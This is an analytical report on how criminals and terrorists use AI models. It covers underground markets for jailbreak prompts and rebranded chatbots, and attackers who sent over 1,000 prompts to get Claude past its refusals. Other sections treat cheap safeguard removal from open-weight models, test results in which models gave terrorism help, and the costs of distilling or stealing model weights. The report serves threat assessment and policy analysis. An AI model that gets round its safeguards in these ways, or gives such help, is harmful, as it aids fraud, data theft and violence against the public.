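Criminals mostly trade access to other people's models, along with prompts for misusing them. RED Security, a Russian security company, examined more than 700,000 adverts on underground forums from October 2025 to October 2026. The number of adverts for AI tools for attacks or fraud rose about fivefold in a year, according to CNews' *RED Security* (2026). A quarter of these adverts offered deepfakes, often for getting past identity checks at banks and exchanges. Another 22% offered prompts meant to bypass public models' safeguards.

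Bitsight, another security company, followed 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller whose hacking tool runs on stolen access keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The keys' owners pay for the computing, and the seller has no model of its own (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, 2026). Sandle's *AI-as-a-service* (2026) also describes a criminal market that shares tools, prompts and access more than it develops AI. Ciancaglini and Sancho reached the same conclusion about 2025 in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*.

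Some vendors offer chatbots that they call their own. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) counted at least three active vendors, which charged $30 to $200 a month and probably had more than 1,000 customers in total. The vendors of one chatbot say it blends open-weight models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Meta and others. The vendors may have fine-tuned such models.

Some products sold as "hacker AI" are existing models under a new name. Researchers from the company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia studied the leaked code of one and found an open Mistral model with instructions to play an unrestricted AI, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. It mainly repeated public articles on cybersecurity, and its advertised tools for scanning networks and generating viruses didn't exist. About 200 of its 4,000 registered users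 had paid. The creator of WormGPT, the best-known name in this market, closed the original in August 2023. Rapid7 (2026) found that the modern versions share none of its code and often just pass questions to a commercial model.

Kriminal, a chatbot that advertises openly to criminals, has no model of its own either. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the website's code lists xAI's Grok as the chatbot's main engine. The chatbot also called itself Grok when the researchers asked, but chatbots can misidentify themselves, so the code is better evidence. The code lists Anthropic's Claude too, but Todd notes in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that nothing else confirms that link. Paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 a month. The site claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or only about eight messages per user.

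Nearly all these findings come from companies that sell protection against cybercrime and profit when customers are worried. ThreatDown ends its article on Kriminal with an advert for a report that gives readers "six months to prepare". Group-IB says that new forum threads about AI rose by 371% between 2019 and 2025, but its yearly figures show that nearly all of the rise came in 2023 and that the 2025 count was slightly below the 2023 one. But the vendors have little reason to invent the finding that criminals don't build models, because a gang with its own AI would frighten customers more.

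University researchers, who have no security product to sell, give a less alarming account. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and studied 3,202 threads closely. They found little evidence that AI was turning beginners into hackers. People who could already program used it to save time, and it had the largest effect on mass-produced fraud, such as fake social-media accounts and some romance scams. Users complained that ways around commercial safeguards usually stopped working within days. The self-described developers of one criminal chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

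Hughes and colleagues studied the cybercrime underground, not serious organised crime, and people who use AI successfully may not post about it. Other academic work also suggests a small market. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three forums for the names of models without safeguards. Only 32 of the 16,106 listings collected involved such models.

### Attacks with commercial models

Criminals have still done serious damage with ordinary commercial models. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported in early 2026 that someone had used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* describes one unknown hacker, active for about a month from December 2025, but the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* refers to a group.

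The attackers took up to 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit's figure of 195 million identities is well above Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died. Claude refused to help at first, and the attackers sent more than 1,000 prompts to get past its refusals. Gambit says the attackers also got help from ChatGPT, but OpenAI says its models refused the requests that broke its rules. Both AI companies banned the accounts after the attackers had taken the data.

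CyberCartel, a hacking group that has attacked Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade, went further by giving AI agents different jobs. Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, published in October 2026, describes a system built from Claude, Grok and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some agents compared ways to attack a target, and another made the final choice. Straiker accessed a copy of the group's database, which held 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers.

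The group aimed this system at more than 400 banks and other financial organisations. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* stresses that this figure counts targets, not successful break-ins. The news site The Information has seen records stolen from one institution, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, but Straiker gives no total for break-ins or stolen money. Straiker sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such a case.

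When the models refused a request, CyberCartel's system used attack code that the group had written in advance. AI therefore added speed and scale to skills the group already had. After Straiker's discovery, Anthropic revoked the group's access key. No company could have cut off the group's access if it had been running an open-weight model on its own machines.

Trend Micro found two more campaigns, apparently by separate groups, that used AI agents against governments and financial organisations in Latin America. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers increasingly used AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software.

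AI-assisted attacks can be clumsy. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attackers had encrypted the victim's files in a way that made recovery impossible. Positive Technologies and ITMO University reviewed 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. The AI acted almost independently in only five of them, and some of those five were lawful research or tests, according to Kommersant.

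### What terrorists do, and what models refuse

Known terrorist use also involves models that other people built. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI helped with planning or preparation. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, gives these figures in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. The figures don't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

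Hadley also reports what happened when his organisation asked 27 models for help with terrorism. The sample included 23 open-weight models and four closed ones, which users can reach only through a company's service. Each model received single questions with no follow-up, and the testers graded nearly 2,500 answers:

- 57% were full refusals.
- 15% opened with a refusal or warning but then gave the requested content anyway.
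- About a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.
- 15 of the 27 models gave at least one such answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but answered about two-thirds of questions about keeping an operation secret or using AI agents to plan it. They answered the same technical request between 17% and 42% of the time, depending on the reason the user gave. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, refused the most, so open models don't necessarily refuse less than closed ones before anyone modifies them. But two open models answered 89% and 100% of the requests after other people had removed their safeguards.

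The test used single questions, and persistent users would probably get more out of the models. But it was a pilot that covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Hadley directs the test and wants developers to adopt others like it, so the results need independent checking.

An earlier article in the same journal argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, because they prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley agrees about their preferences but draws the opposite conclusion, because an open-weight model without safeguards is also cheap and simple, and no company can see who is using it. On either view, terrorists have little reason to train a model themselves, which is slow and difficult.

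### How much access helps

A model can give a dangerous answer that the user cannot act on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial, tested this in a real laboratory. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet.

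In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for beginners, but AI could still be useful to them.

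The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The result also applies best to hands-on work. In a cyberattack, an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself, so the user needs less skill. Even so, Hughes and colleagues found that beginners gained little, at least on the forums they studied.

### Open-weight models and how far they trail

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A group that can accept that delay can use nearly the best AI available without training anything.

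The gap seems wider for hacking. Kommersant reports that Positive Technologies and ITMO University put it at 5 to 13 months. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. CTC Sentinel reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Moonshot AI published K3's weights later that month.

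The download is free, but running a large model takes several data-centre chips. Kimi K2, an earlier model, has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which take up 500 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one standard server with eight H100s would be enough. The chips would cost about $250,000 to buy, or $140,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour each. CTC Sentinel gives the size of the newest generation as 2.8 trillion parameters. A model that large would need 18 H100s for its weights alone, which in practice means three servers with about $740,000 worth of chips.

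One server could handle many conversations at once, which is enough for most gangs. It would cost much less per year than one engineer on a secret training project. A group could also rent time on someone else's copy of a model. Help Net Security mentions a reseller offering an open-weight model for about a twentieth of its official price.

Removing a model's safeguards adds little to the cost. CTC Sentinel cites an experiment that did it for less than $200 on a 70-billion-parameter model, and researchers have since shown it is possible with K2. The process gets harder with larger models and can make them less capable. At the rental price used above, $200 buys about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the fine-tuning that the MIRI draft allows.

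Users of criminal forums in the study by Hughes and colleagues considered open models slow, demanding to run and much worse than commercial ones, but that may be changing. In 2026, Bitsight saw mentions of the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek rise sharply, and found the more skilled forum members moving towards open weights. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by about 9%.

If the trend continues, skilled criminals will increasingly run models themselves, but they will still depend on lawful companies to train those models and choose to give them away. Criminals can't control when the next model appears or how good it is.

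### Copying a stronger model

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, and attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, since it competes with these companies and supports tighter limits on China's access to chips.

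A rough calculation shows what copying on this scale would cost. Suppose each of 13 million answers averages 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. That comes to 26 billion tokens. At $15 per million, a typical price for one of Anthropic's mid-range models, the answers would cost about $390,000. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and MiniMax's M2 model uses about 10 billion parameters at a time:

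6 × 10^10 parameters × 2.6×10^10 tokens ≈ 1.6×10^21 FLOP

At the prices used earlier, this much computing costs about $3,500. Several rounds of training and failed attempts would raise the figure, but the answers would still cost much more than the computing.

A rich criminal group could afford to distill a model like Claude, but it would also need a capable model to start from and people who could train it. MiniMax had both, and it spent $141 million a year on R&D compute for work that distillation couldn't replace. A criminal group could start from an open-weight model, but it would have little reason to, because if it had enough access to Claude to collect 13 million answers, it could use Claude for its crimes. Copying makes sense mainly for a group that expects to lose that access or wants to avoid being watched.

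Distillation also can't take a group past the best models, because the copy learns only from the stronger model's answers, including its mistakes. Further training, such as practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, could make the copy better than the original. But the group would then face all the difficulties of new research and training that it hoped to avoid by copying.

### Stealing the weights

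A thief who stole a closed model's weights would get all of its ability at once and could run it without supervision. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) divides possible attackers into five classes, with a rough limit on what each could put into one operation:

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
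| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, rich terrorist group or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | A capable state's ordinary operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Crime syndicates are in the third class, so a company could be safe from them and still lose its weights to a state. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim it could stop states that targeted it specifically. Outsiders can't easily check such claims.

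The limits describe typical attackers, and some criminals have far more than $1 million. The Prince Group's estimated project budget was about $100 million a year. It couldn't quickly turn that money into a team of elite hackers, but it could offer an employee of an AI company a very large bribe. People with permission to use a model have leaked weights before. Meta's first LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024, Mistral AI said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. There appears to be no public case of a crime syndicate stealing the weights of a frontier model.

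Developers keep the sizes of their best closed models secret. If such a model had 2.8 trillion parameters, a thief would need three servers to run it, the same as for an open model of that size. The servers would draw about 31 kilowatts, roughly what 28 American homes use, so an ordinary commercial building could house them. The thief might also need the developer's software, or engineers who could write a replacement.

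A group that stole the best companies' model weights could fine-tune them and possibly get ahead of those companies. It is uncertain how much the model would improve, as it would be if a rogue developer fine-tuned its own best model. But of all the routes open to a criminal group, theft followed by fine-tuning seems the most likely to give it something that lawful companies don't have.

### Each route under the ban

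A ban like MIRI's would not stop most of today's misuse, because criminals could keep abusing the models on sale or reselling them under other names. But those models would stop getting stronger. Companies could spend years improving the models' safeguards, and criminals would have just as long to look for weaknesses.

Free models would remain in circulation, and 16 unregistered H100s would be enough to run many of them. The largest recent models wouldn't quite fit, because 16 H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes per chip, so 16 H200s would have enough. MIRI's later proposal to register clusters by memory as well as computing power could bring such clusters under supervision if the memory limit were low enough.

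The ban would largely end the supply of better free models. Today, a criminal who wants a free model as good as the best closed one only has to wait about four months for a company to publish one. Companies could still publish strong models they had trained before the ban, unless the coalition prevented it. If none did, free models would stay behind the best closed models by about four months of pre-ban progress.

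Distillation could narrow that gap. The worked example above used 1.6×10^21 FLOP, far below the draft's fine-tuning limit of 10^23 FLOP, so a group could copy from the best remaining models without breaking the compute rules. Providers could make this harder by monitoring for customers who collect answers in bulk. Even if they failed, the copy would stop improving as it approached the original, because no company would be releasing a stronger model to copy.

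A ban would make stealing a frontier model more tempting, because the model would stay among the best in the world for years. Today a stolen model loses its lead within months, when companies release better ones. Companies and governments would therefore have to protect model weights for much longer than they do now, including weights held by developers that the ban had put out of business.
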